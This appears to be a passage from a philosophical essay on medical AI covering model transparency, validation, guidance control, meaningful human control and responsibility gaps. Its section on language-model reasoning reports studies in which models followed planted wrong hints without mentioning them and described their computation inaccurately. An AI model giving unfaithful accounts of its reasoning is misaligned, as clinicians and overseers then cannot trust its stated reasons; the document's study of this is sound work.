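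1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, which is roughly the average for these patients.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's other features give him a score of −1.8, or a 14% risk, and that the model subtracts 0.4 because he has asthma. His predicted risk falls to 10%. If the model should have added 0.4 instead, the right figure was 20%. A doctor would object to the asthma rule if she saw it, but she could easily miss the error if she saw only the total, because a 10% risk looks unremarkable.

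A doctor who can see the curve can disregard the low score and admit her patient. She can also tell the developers, who can delete or redraw the asthma term. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had not recognised either problem.

Redrawing a curve steers the process, but it changes the model for every later patient. A hospital would have good reason not to let each doctor do this during a shift, since nobody would have tested the changed model. The doctor can sometimes steer through the input instead. In this model, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises an average patient's risk from 10% to at least 23%. If she sees that most of her patient's extra risk comes from his temperature, and he feels cool to the touch, she can take it again, correct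 the record and rerun the model. She could do that with an opaque model too, but she would be less likely to know which number to check.

Making the model readable sacrificed very little accuracy here. Its area under the curve was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best unreadable method tested, though the old neural networks were not rerun for the comparison. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the readable model and the best unreadable one were practically equal. But the readable model for that task had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could study them all at the bedside, so Caruana and colleagues suggest showing the doctor those that contribute most to her patient's score. Both tasks used tables of test results and medical history, and Mishra thinks readable models are unlikely to match unreadable ones on tasks such as classifying images.

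Even a perfectly readable model shows only which patterns it uses. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their model's curves as causal effects, and explaining the asthma pattern required doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics.

### Critical engagement

*Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2026) argues that this kind of exchange between a doctor's knowledge and a model's reasons is valuable in itself as a way to improve medical practice. The paper uses "critical engagement" to mean that a practitioner looks at why a model made its recommendation, assesses those reasons, and then decides whether to change her mind. Savulescu also co-wrote the chapter that compares medical AI to a hammer.

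In Lim and colleagues' main example, a doctor favours one treatment and a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, finds that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain disease, and changes her plan. Lim and colleagues admit that the patient would have done equally well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque model. But because the model was transparent, she learned something she can use for her next patient, and she might have caught the model's mistake if the link with ethnicity had been spurious.

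They think that a doctor who disagrees with an accurate but opaque model must either keep to her own judgement and expect worse results, or follow the model and sacrifice her integrity by acting against her convictions without knowing why they are wrong. The claim about integrity seems overstated. If she believes that the model is right more often than she is, she acts on her own conviction when she follows it, just as a patient does when he follows his doctor's advice. But she does lose the chance to learn from the disagreement.

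Lim and colleagues say that transparency is a reason for hospitals to prefer a model, but one they must weigh against accuracy and efficiency. They do not claim that transparency is necessary for the justified use of AI, or that transparent models are always better overall. They also point out that critical engagement takes time, and that in an emergency the delay may outweigh the benefit. The junior doctor in her busy department might have had little use for a full account of the system's reasoning.

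It is also unclear how much explanations improve the veto in practice. Lim and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on automated advice. But in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Lim and colleagues respond that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train clinicians to use them. That might work, but it still needs testing.

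### Can a doctor use an approximate explanation?

Lim and colleagues count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they leave open whether anyone can produce such explanations for the opaque models worth using. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts it. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Sune Holm (2023), who is not the Holm of the chest-pain case, reports her claim that post hoc explanations "must be wrong" because they misrepresent how the model arrives at its output. She wants developers to build readable models instead and disputes the assumption that such models are less accurate.

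Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen have similar doubts. Lim and colleagues report that Babic and Cohen suggest post hoc explanations cannot guide action, earn trust or support practices such as blame, because these explanations do not give the real reasons for the output. These doubts alone do not support Rudin's preference for readable models, since someone who shares them could still choose an opaque model because it is more accurate, and do without an explanation.

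Sune Holm thinks an explanation can be useful without being exact. The ideal gas law simplifies how real gases behave, yet it helps people understand them, and a simplified model of an AI system might do the same. This is a fair reply to the claim that every approximation is useless. But chemists know fairly well when the gas law fails. A doctor usually can't tell whether an approximation holds for a given patient, and it may well be least accurate for unusual patients, for whom she most needs it.

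A further problem with heat maps is that they show which parts of a scan mattered most to the output, but not what about those parts mattered. If the map highlights the lower left lung, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow there will probably assume that the model responded to the shadow, when it may have responded to something else nearby. Sune Holm calls this an interpretability gap and suggests adding text that names the feature, though this would help only if the text were correct.

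### The reasons a language model writes

Language models produce such text easily, and researchers often treat it as a view of how the model works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, analysed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. Of the 35 that dealt with medical AI, 14 relied on it as a way to interpret the model. (GPT-4o did the classifying, so the count is approximate.)

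Barez and colleagues call a stated explanation faithful if it identifies the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Each stated step should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on those steps and not on something unstated, and no critical cause should be missing, though the explanation need not mention every calculation. In an example they give, researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

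Researchers usually can't look inside the commercial models that doctors use, so they change the input and see whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the models gave an answer and up to five reasons, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

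In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with 150 questions on six other models, two of them specialised for medicine. When they removed a clinical concept that a model had cited, the model's answer changed 23.3% of the time.

These figures are hard to interpret because removing a genuine reason may not change the conclusion. If a patient has five signs of a heart attack, a good doctor might mention all five, yet she would keep her diagnosis if any one of them were missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

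The same problem affects Bolla and colleagues' most striking result. The cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), which they take as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. They may be right, but the difference could also reflect how much evidence the model had. A model with plenty of evidence for an answer will tend to be right and to keep its answer when one fact is removed, while a weakly supported answer may change whichever fact the researchers remove.

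Afolabi and colleagues also say that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. But they calculated the rate of harm from the 86 to 92 questions that a model had answered correctly, and the rate of improvement from the 8 to 14 that it had got wrong. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when they removed steps.

Their other main test is harder to explain away because the researchers knew what had changed the answers. They added a hint to each question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

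| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out a quoted fact (Afolabi and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answer changed about 10% of the time |
| Remove a cited concept (Bolla and colleagues) | Six others, including MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini | Answer changed 23.3% of the time |
| Add a wrong hint (Afolabi and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Models followed it 74–85% of the time; Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half of cases, the others' almost never |

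Real cases seldom give away the answer, but they do contain other people's opinions. Suppose a referral letter suggests diagnosis A, and a language model picks A because of the letter but justifies its choice with three paragraphs about the ECG. The doctor would take this as independent support for the letter, although the model only repeated the letter's diagnosis. Something like this seems to have happened in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the system often repeated physicians' diagnoses despite instructions to ignore them.

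One test went better. Earlier researchers had found that models picked up irrelevant patterns, such as the correct answer always being option B, and never mentioned them. When Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar test, the patterns had almost no effect on the answers. Results from old models may therefore not apply to new ones, and the figures in the table may also go out of date. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) uses a more direct test. It edits a model's written reasoning about a medical image, for instance by changing which side of the body a finding is on, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

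A doctor can still use the reasons a model gives when they don't match how it reached its output. If a chatbot's answer cites a particular change on the ECG, she can check whether the change is there and whether it supports the diagnosis. Lim and colleagues would call this a justification, because it concerns whether a decision is right, rather than an explanation of how the system reached it. They worry that a model built to justify outputs would be like a skilled speaker hired to defend whatever the doctor decides. They also suggest that a language model could put another model's workings into everyday language, but the translation could also be unfaithful.

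A clinician should check what the explanation says about her patient, but she should not assume that it reveals what the answer depended on. This also matters legally, since one criterion in US rules is whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. A hospital cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer by having experts grade the text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that an answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it, so testers have to change something and observe the effect.

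### Relying on tests instead

Perhaps a clinician doesn't need to know how an output arose if she knows how often such outputs are right. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that tested reliability can justify relying on an opaque system. Sune Holm discusses a similar position, which he calls the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output if the system has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. Beyond accuracy on old records, its supporters want tests in many different populations which show that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. Mishra also argues that medicine can deal with the main objections to opaque systems without requiring explanations.

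Sune Holm accepts that validation is sometimes enough, but thinks it falls short when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He borrows an example in which an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is more likely to go well than the alternatives. Holm concludes that she needs an explanation of the output.

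The patient may not need an explanation of the system's ranking. She probably wants to know how long women like her live after each operation, how often the cancer returns, and how each treatment would affect her life. She could learn this from good trials even if nobody could explain the ranking. The ranking alone is not enough, but the missing information is mostly about the treatments rather than the software.

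His other, stronger argument is that an AI output cannot by itself determine what to do, because a treatment decision depends on what matters to the patient as well as on facts about her condition. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who would find a certain treatment very bad because it would stop her doing something she loves. No statistic can settle whether she should have the treatment, however accurate the system that produced the statistic.

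In the chest-pain case, a faithful explanation of the 76% for condition A might have listed the patient's symptoms, ECG and blood results, all of which fit A. That would probably have made the junior doctor more confident in the treatment that harmed him. It would not have shown her whether the likely benefit was worth the risk that he had E.

Sune Holm calls clinicians epistemically responsible, meaning that they have to fit the output into a fuller picture of the patient and be able to justify their resulting reasoning. He adds that they should have the means to do this. A hospital does not provide those means if it gives its doctors only a percentage to work with.

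### What an average leaves unknown

The asthma rule also shows how a system can pass a test and still be dangerous. The old records showed how asthmatic patients did after intensive treatment, and the model was right about that. But doctors needed to know how these patients would do if a hospital sent them home, which the records did not show. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Removing the asthma rule might even lower the model's score on the old records, since the rule describes a real pattern in them.

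A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit would be a much better test, but its average result, like a drug trial's, could still hide the harm to one group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model's advice saves 6 lives among 950 patients without asthma and leads to 3 extra deaths among 50 patients with it. The trial would show a net gain of 3 lives, and the hospital might reasonably adopt the model. A doctor would then be wrong to follow it for an asthmatic patient, despite good evidence that it works on average.

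Researchers could find this by reporting results for asthmatics separately. They can't do so for every combination of age, illness and medication, because most combinations include too few people. An earlier test of the model also can't show whether today's blood sample was contaminated, or whether the patient stopped taking his tablets last week. A readable model can help with the blood sample by showing how much the score depends on it, but it can't show that the patient stopped his tablets if nobody recorded it, so the doctor has to ask him.

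## Does moral responsibility require control over the process?

The second step of the argument against the tool model is that a person is responsible for a result only if she controls the process that produced it. This is doubtful even when no machine is involved. When an experienced doctor looks at an ECG and thinks of a heart attack, she can't follow how her brain produced the thought, and she couldn't have controlled that process at the time. If a student asks her why, she will point to features of the tracing, but she may be working out those reasons after the fact. People still hold her responsible for the diagnosis.

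A critic can reasonably reply that the doctor's brain is at least her own, while the software belongs to somebody else. But this reply makes responsibility depend on whether the process is the doctor's own rather than on whether she controls it, since a process can be her own even if she neither inspects nor steers it.

### Guidance control

In an influential 1998 account, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) divides guidance control into two conditions. The mechanism that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, has to respond to reasons, and it has to be her own.

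A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead a person to notice a strong reason to do something else and to act on it. A man with agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to leave the house. His fear does not respond to that reason, so he lacks guidance control over staying indoors. A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it, which requires her to see, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects. Someone who acts under brainwashing does not meet this condition.

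A person can have guidance control without being able to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Sally, who steers a dual-control car to the right. Her instructor would have steered it right if she had tried to go any other way, so the car would have turned right whatever she did. But he never touched the controls, and she turned for her own reasons, so she is responsible for the turn. The tool model relies heavily on the clinician's ability to reject the output, but on this account that ability matters less than how she came to accept the output.

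The junior doctor with the chest-pain patient seems to have guidance control. If the patient had told her that he had E, she would presumably have withheld the treatment, and she knew that people would judge her by what she did. A clinician who has clicked through two hundred alerts in one shift may accept them out of a habit that hardly any reason would interrupt. If so, she has little guidance control, even though the software lets her refuse each one.

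It is less obvious whether guidance control covers the system's error. The junior doctor had guidance control over her decision to rely on the system, but not over its erroneous output, because the calculation was not her own mechanism and would not have changed in response to her reasons. Fischer and Ravizza extend their account to consequences, and require, roughly, that the outcome depended on what the person did. The patient's injury met this condition because he would not have received the treatment without the doctor's order, so she had guidance control over the harm.

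This still doesn't show that she deserves blame. Suppose a nurse gives an injection from a vial the manufacturer mislabelled. She has guidance control over the injection and the injury that follows, but her ignorance excuses her from blame because she had no reason to suspect the label was wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give another example of responsibility without control over a process. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. But it matters whether tossing a coin was a sensible method. If two patients have an equal claim to the last ventilator, a doctor who tosses a coin has to answer for choosing a lottery, but if a lottery was fair, she is not to blame for the fact that one of them lost. Similarly, a clinician has to answer for her choice to rely on an AI system, and a good defence of that choice is that the system is usually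 right.

### Earlier choices

A driver too drunk to brake in time has little control when he hits a cyclist, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. A person can be responsible for an outcome she could not control at the time if she was responsible for getting into that position. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, point out that blame can also trace back to somebody else, as when one person sabotages a car and another crashes it.

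Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracing to pilots. An airliner's collision avoidance system can swerve away from another aircraft, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, though they can override it. Before takeoff, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, whether the systems around him will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and is later "locked-in" to a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the collision. But he can't inspect everything himself. If he did his part and the engineers or inspectors did not do theirs, responsibility may trace back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty not to make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult.

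Suppose a family doctor buys an AI system for her own practice, and the test report shows that hardly anyone over 85 took part in the tests. She uses it on a man of 90, it misdiagnoses him, and nothing in the output could have warned her. Her responsibility traces back to the decision to use the system on people like him. Now suppose the report contained no such warning and she read it carefully. Tracing then leads back to a reasonable purchase, and the comparison with the drunk driver fails, because he made the road more dangerous by drinking, while she may have made her patients safer on average. She could foresee that the system would sometimes be wrong, but she could foresee the same of her own judgement.

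The junior doctor didn't choose her system at all, so responsibility traces back to the people who bought it and required her to use it. She did have some smaller choices, and part of the responsibility would trace back to her if she had skipped the training session, or had seen the system overlook E the month before and told nobody. An order to use the system doesn't excuse someone who knows that it is dangerous for the patient she is treating, but the order does remove one of the main reasons for blaming a user, which is that she decided to take the risk.

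### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments have demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because nobody had said precisely what that phrase meant. They agree with earlier writers that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. They propose treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and applying a version of guidance control to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

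Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it did not track the difference between the animals. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes a medical version in which a network sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information left in the image.

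Whether a device tracks something can also depend on what its user knows. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a crew that doesn't.

We can test the chest-pain system in the same way. Suppose the treatment for A had been harmless to people with E, or twice as dangerous. If the system would have recommended it just as firmly in either case, the software did not track the danger. But the tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the doctors, so software that does not track the danger may be acceptable if doctors reliably catch the dangerous recommendations. A doctor using the AI Clinician could catch its bad advice for the waterlogged patient, but perhaps not its bad advice based on the abnormal blood result. An advisory system can therefore satisfy the condition for some errors but not others.

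The second condition is also called tracing, though here it concerns understanding more than earlier choices. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately react to her because of those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a weapon can fail this condition even if its programmers know its limits well. The programmers may feel no responsibility for its use because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions.

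Something similar can happen when a medical AI company's terms of use say that users alone are responsible. The company's engineers know the most about when the system fails, but under those terms they can regard the consequences as someone else's concern. Clinicians know that people will blame them but not when the system fails, so nobody has both kinds of understanding. This seems a better objection to such terms than the clinician's lack of local control, because a company could address it by sharing what it knows and accepting that it must answer for the results.

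Neither condition requires local control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control without being close to the event in space or time. A hospital safety officer who knew how often the system failed for each group of patients, and who expected to answer for those failures, could satisfy the tracing condition from home. This makes the account realistic about modern medicine, but it also means, oddly, that a system could be under meaningful human control while the clinician at the bedside merely carried out its recommendations.

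Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, avoid that result by making the account stricter for medicine. They say that physicians in particular must have control, and that it isn't enough to trace responsibility to just anyone in the chain, such as a lawmaker. They also say that patients' reasons must count.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's main example is NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Its makers have not fully disclosed how it calculates the score. According to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whom they cite, the inputs include criminal records, past sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey may just mean that the patient lives in a rural area. In another case they cite, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of a high score,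 which later turned out to have counted her pet's medication. Her score would have been the same whether or not she misused drugs, which was what the doctors needed to know. She could have told them about the pet, but they gave her no chance.

Doctors are formally allowed to ignore the score. But Oliva says that those who prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and even losing their licence, so a doctor who disbelieves the score is safest following it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio note that liability is supposed to make professionals take responsibility for their decisions, and here it has the opposite effect. They rely on legal analysis, journalism and clinicians' published worries, so it is unclear how often doctors act against their own judgement for this reason. The case does show that a doctor may lack meaningful control for reasons that have little to do with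 opacity, since she could understand exactly why the score was wrong and still be afraid to act on it.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* also requires meaningful human control over medical AI, and proposes five rules to secure it: the primacy of clinical judgement, a ban on forced automation, traceability and explainability, openness with patients, and clinical authority that stays with clinicians. The paper adds that a clinician fails in her professional responsibility if she refuses, without justification, to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors, or if she uses it without interpreting its output for her patient. On this view, the junior doctor was right to use the chest-pain system if it was as good as she believed. Her guideline arguably didn't break the ban on forced automation either, since it required her to consult the system but not to obey it.

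### Relying on other people's work

A clinician can't check everything she uses, so she needs some rule about when she may rely on others. Verdicchio and Perin begin with due diligence, under which designers, manufacturers, distributors and users each have duties to assess and control risks. Designers must build systems that others can evaluate, providers must tell users about the risks and watch for harm after release, and users must take care with each patient. The principle of confidence depends on these duties, since the clinician may rely on the system partly because others were supposed to test it.

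Verdicchio and Perin describe an attitude of "alert confidence", in which a clinician trusts the system until there are signs of fault, including outputs that differ significantly from those she is used to. She should then verify that the system is working, perhaps with its designers. If an explanation accompanying the output suggests that it is unreliable, she should reassess the case herself.

They concede in their conclusion that relying on the principle of confidence would be imprudent when a machine learning system is opaque. It may be better, they say, to require the doctor to reach her diagnosis independently, whether or not there are visible signs of malfunction. This defeats much of the proposal's purpose, because opaque systems are the ones she most needs permission to rely on.

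The concession seems to go too far. Few doctors could follow how a hospital laboratory's analyser turns a blood sample into a number, but they rely on the number because the laboratory tests its machines and recalls bad results. A doctor who relies on an opaque AI system is doing much the same thing if someone has done comparable work for that system. If nobody has, the opacity makes her confidence imprudent.

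She can also find signs of fault without following the process. The input may be wrong, as when the record lists a high fever but the patient's skin is cool. The patient may belong to a group that the tests left out. The recommendation may conflict with something she can see, or colleagues may have reported the same mistake before. A careful clinician could notice these signs, and a hospital could train her to look for them.

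Other supposed signs are less useful. An unexpected diagnosis might mean that the system is failing, or that it has noticed something she missed, as it is meant to. In the earlier example with independent errors, the system was right in most of the disagreements. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look again without assuming that the system is wrong.

An AI system can also mislead a doctor by agreeing with her. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clinicians tend to accept an AI system's confirmation of their first impression uncritically. They estimated that this leads to false confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. When an imaging system fails to mark a cancer, the case Verdicchio and Perin use to introduce the problem, the doctor may have no sign that anything is wrong.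 If she looked at the scan with ordinary care and the tumour was hard to see, the principle of confidence should protect her.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

If a clinician has such an excuse, Matthias's responsibility gap may seem to return, because nobody would be to blame for a serious harm. Several philosophers deny that such gaps exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that AI creates a gap, which he finds both in pessimists, who want to stop or scale back AI, and in optimists, who want to bridge the gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that using autonomous AI does not cause a gap.

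Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that we can learn from talk of responsibility gaps in medicine about professional obligations that healthcare workers had before anyone used AI. This is plausible to a point, since patients already suffered harms that no single doctor caused, and anyone who asks who is responsible for an AI system's advice soon has to ask the same about a guideline or a laboratory result. But old obligations may not be enough to guide clinicians in a new situation. For example, a doctor's duty to check a colleague's advice gives her little guidance on how to check advice from a system she can't question.

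Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but there is no human to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the two conditions in the definition can't both be met.

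This argument succeeds against their definition, but perhaps not against the worry behind it. A customer of a bankrupt company can have a claim to her money even when nobody is left to pay her. An injured patient might similarly have a claim to have someone answer for what happened, even if nobody can. One can also define a responsibility gap as a harm that merely *seems* to call for blame. Such harms clearly exist, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

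Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people see responsibility gaps where there are none. Sometimes a bad outcome was just an accident, and sometimes people consider only those present when it happened, although someone who acted earlier is to blame. People also imagine a human in the machine's place and wrongly conclude that, because they would blame the human, someone must deserve the same blame now. In the chest-pain case, we may not even blame the human, since a cardiologist who told the junior doctor that A was 76 per cent likely might have been careful. We would blame him if he forgot that the treatment was dangerous for people with E, and then it is natural to ask whether the developers forgot it too.

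They think that the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without that ability can at most be built to behave as if it had it. The drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her has none. The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to prevent or close its control gaps. Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments" (*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, 2025).

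This approach lets a hospital look for a control gap before anyone comes to harm. For example, it could check whether the chest-pain system ever recommends a treatment that is dangerous for someone with one of the other conditions on its list. But the approach depends on knowing which risks are acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't give a general measure of this. They also say that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risks, which seems wrong. The junior doctor may have exposed her patient to an unacceptable risk and still be blameless, because she had no way of knowing about the risk.

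Closing the control gap also wouldn't help a patient who has already been harmed. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "deflationism", the view that responsibility gaps are a false problem, partly because they think AI threatens several forms of responsibility, not only blame. One of these is the ability to account for a decision. Even if everyone agrees that the junior doctor did nothing wrong, she can't tell her patient why the system gave A a probability of 76 per cent.

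### Owing something without deserving blame

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would try to comfort him by telling him that it wasn't his fault, but we would think less of him if he accepted this at once and drove on as if he had only watched the accident. Although he doesn't deserve blame, he seems to owe the child's family something that a bystander does not.

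Some philosophers use this idea to respond to responsibility gaps. Trystan Goetze argues that people who build computer systems are morally entangled with what the systems do, and should take responsibility for the resulting harm even when they are not at fault. Kiener (2025) thinks the challenge of AI is that many people are responsible, not that nobody is. One reason to accept this is that a person can owe others an answer for a harm without meeting the usual conditions for blame.

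In the chest-pain case, the junior doctor could tell the patient what she knew, why she chose the treatment and that she is sorry. The department could explain why it bought the system and why its guideline required her to use it. The developer could say whether its tests had included people with E. Repair might mean paying for the patient's care or changing the software so that the next patient with E is safe, and the junior doctor can't do much about either.

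Injured patients may also need something other than someone to blame. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how victims can make sense of a harm for which nobody can justifiably be held responsible. Its answer gives an important role to attitudes such as resentment. A resentful patient may at least want somebody to acknowledge that the resentment is understandable, which does not require finding anyone at fault.

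Asking people to answer for what they couldn't control is risky. Because the doctor is the one who meets the patient, she may end up making all the apologies while the company says nothing, and a hospital could treat her apology as an admission of fault. If many people owe an answer, each can wait for the others to give it. These risks are reasons to say clearly who owes what, but the doctor still owes an answer because her order led to the injury and the patient was in her care.

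Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe the wider paradox that people use technology to gain control over the world but in doing so create risks they can hardly control. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system to reduce missed diagnoses may well have more control over how many patients get the right diagnosis but less over which ones do. A rule that held only those with full control responsible would excuse people more often as they used more technology, but it is hard to see why buying a machine should reduce what a hospital owes its patients.

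### Reliance, error and harm

Local control includes both inspecting a process and steering it, and the two affect blame differently. Suppose the junior doctor could inspect every step the chest-pain system took to reach its recommendation, and saw that it had ignored the danger for people with E, but could not change any of those steps. She could still reject the recommendation, and we would blame her if she followed it. Now suppose instead that she could adjust every number inside the model but had no idea what any of them did. Her ability to steer the process would not help her protect her patient or make it fairer to blame her.

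So the lack of local control excuses a clinician mainly because of what it prevents her from knowing. Ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have learned what she needed another way, such as by examining the patient, reading the test results or calling a cardiologist. The four clinicians in this table lack local control to the same degree, and none made the system's error, but they are not equally to blame.

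| Clinician | Blame for relying on the output? | Blame for the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the system after a careful check, and saw no sign of fault | No | No |
| Chose it although she knew that nobody had tested it on patients like this one | Yes | Yes, if that is why it failed, even though she could not detect the error |
| Had orders to use it, and saw no sign of fault | No | No |
| Had orders to use it, and ignored a clear sign of fault | Yes, if she was free to reject the output | Yes, if heeding the sign would have prevented it |

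The junior doctor's case falls somewhere between the last two rows. Nothing suggested that the system had malfunctioned, but the system listed E as a possibility. Whether she should have stopped to think about E depends on whether a careful doctor at her stage would have known that the treatment for A could be dangerous for a patient with E.

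## How should moral responsibility for harm be divided?

At least three parties contributed to the harm in the chest-pain case. A company built the system, a hospital bought it and told its staff to use it, and the junior doctor ordered the treatment. The patient met only the doctor, so he will probably blame her first, and some people think she alone should be held responsible. Others think that she should share responsibility with the developer, that everyone involved should volunteer to take on part of it, or that the hospital should answer first.

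### Why blame lands on the nearest person

Smith, Birchley and Ives describe the clinician as a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the nearest human operator to take the blame for a system they barely control.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

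By contrast, the press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses. Elish thinks this was partly because the harm came to light only after months of inquiry, and partly because the machine had failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island the automated system largely worked as designed, which made the operators look like the only part that had failed. The chest-pain case is more like Three Mile Island in this respect.

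A person can be in a crumple zone and still deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Some people were also concerned that the driver had been looking at her phone. If she had, she deserved part of the blame, no matter how badly Uber had designed her job.

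Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), a group at York and Bradford that includes Habli, make a similar point about legal liability in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine, because she absorbs liability for a recommendation she had no part in producing. Injured patients have reason to pursue her, because it is easier to show that a doctor was careless than to find a defect in opaque software. Her employer usually pays, but only after someone has established that she was at fault.

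That finding can hurt her even if it costs her nothing. Clinicians involved in a harmful error sometimes become "second victims", with depression, post-traumatic stress or, in some cases, suicide. Many cope partly by learning from what went wrong, which Lawton and colleagues think will be harder when nobody knows why the system erred. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

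Both terms describe responsibility that lands in the wrong place, so to apply them one first has to work out where it belongs.

### The clinician answers alone

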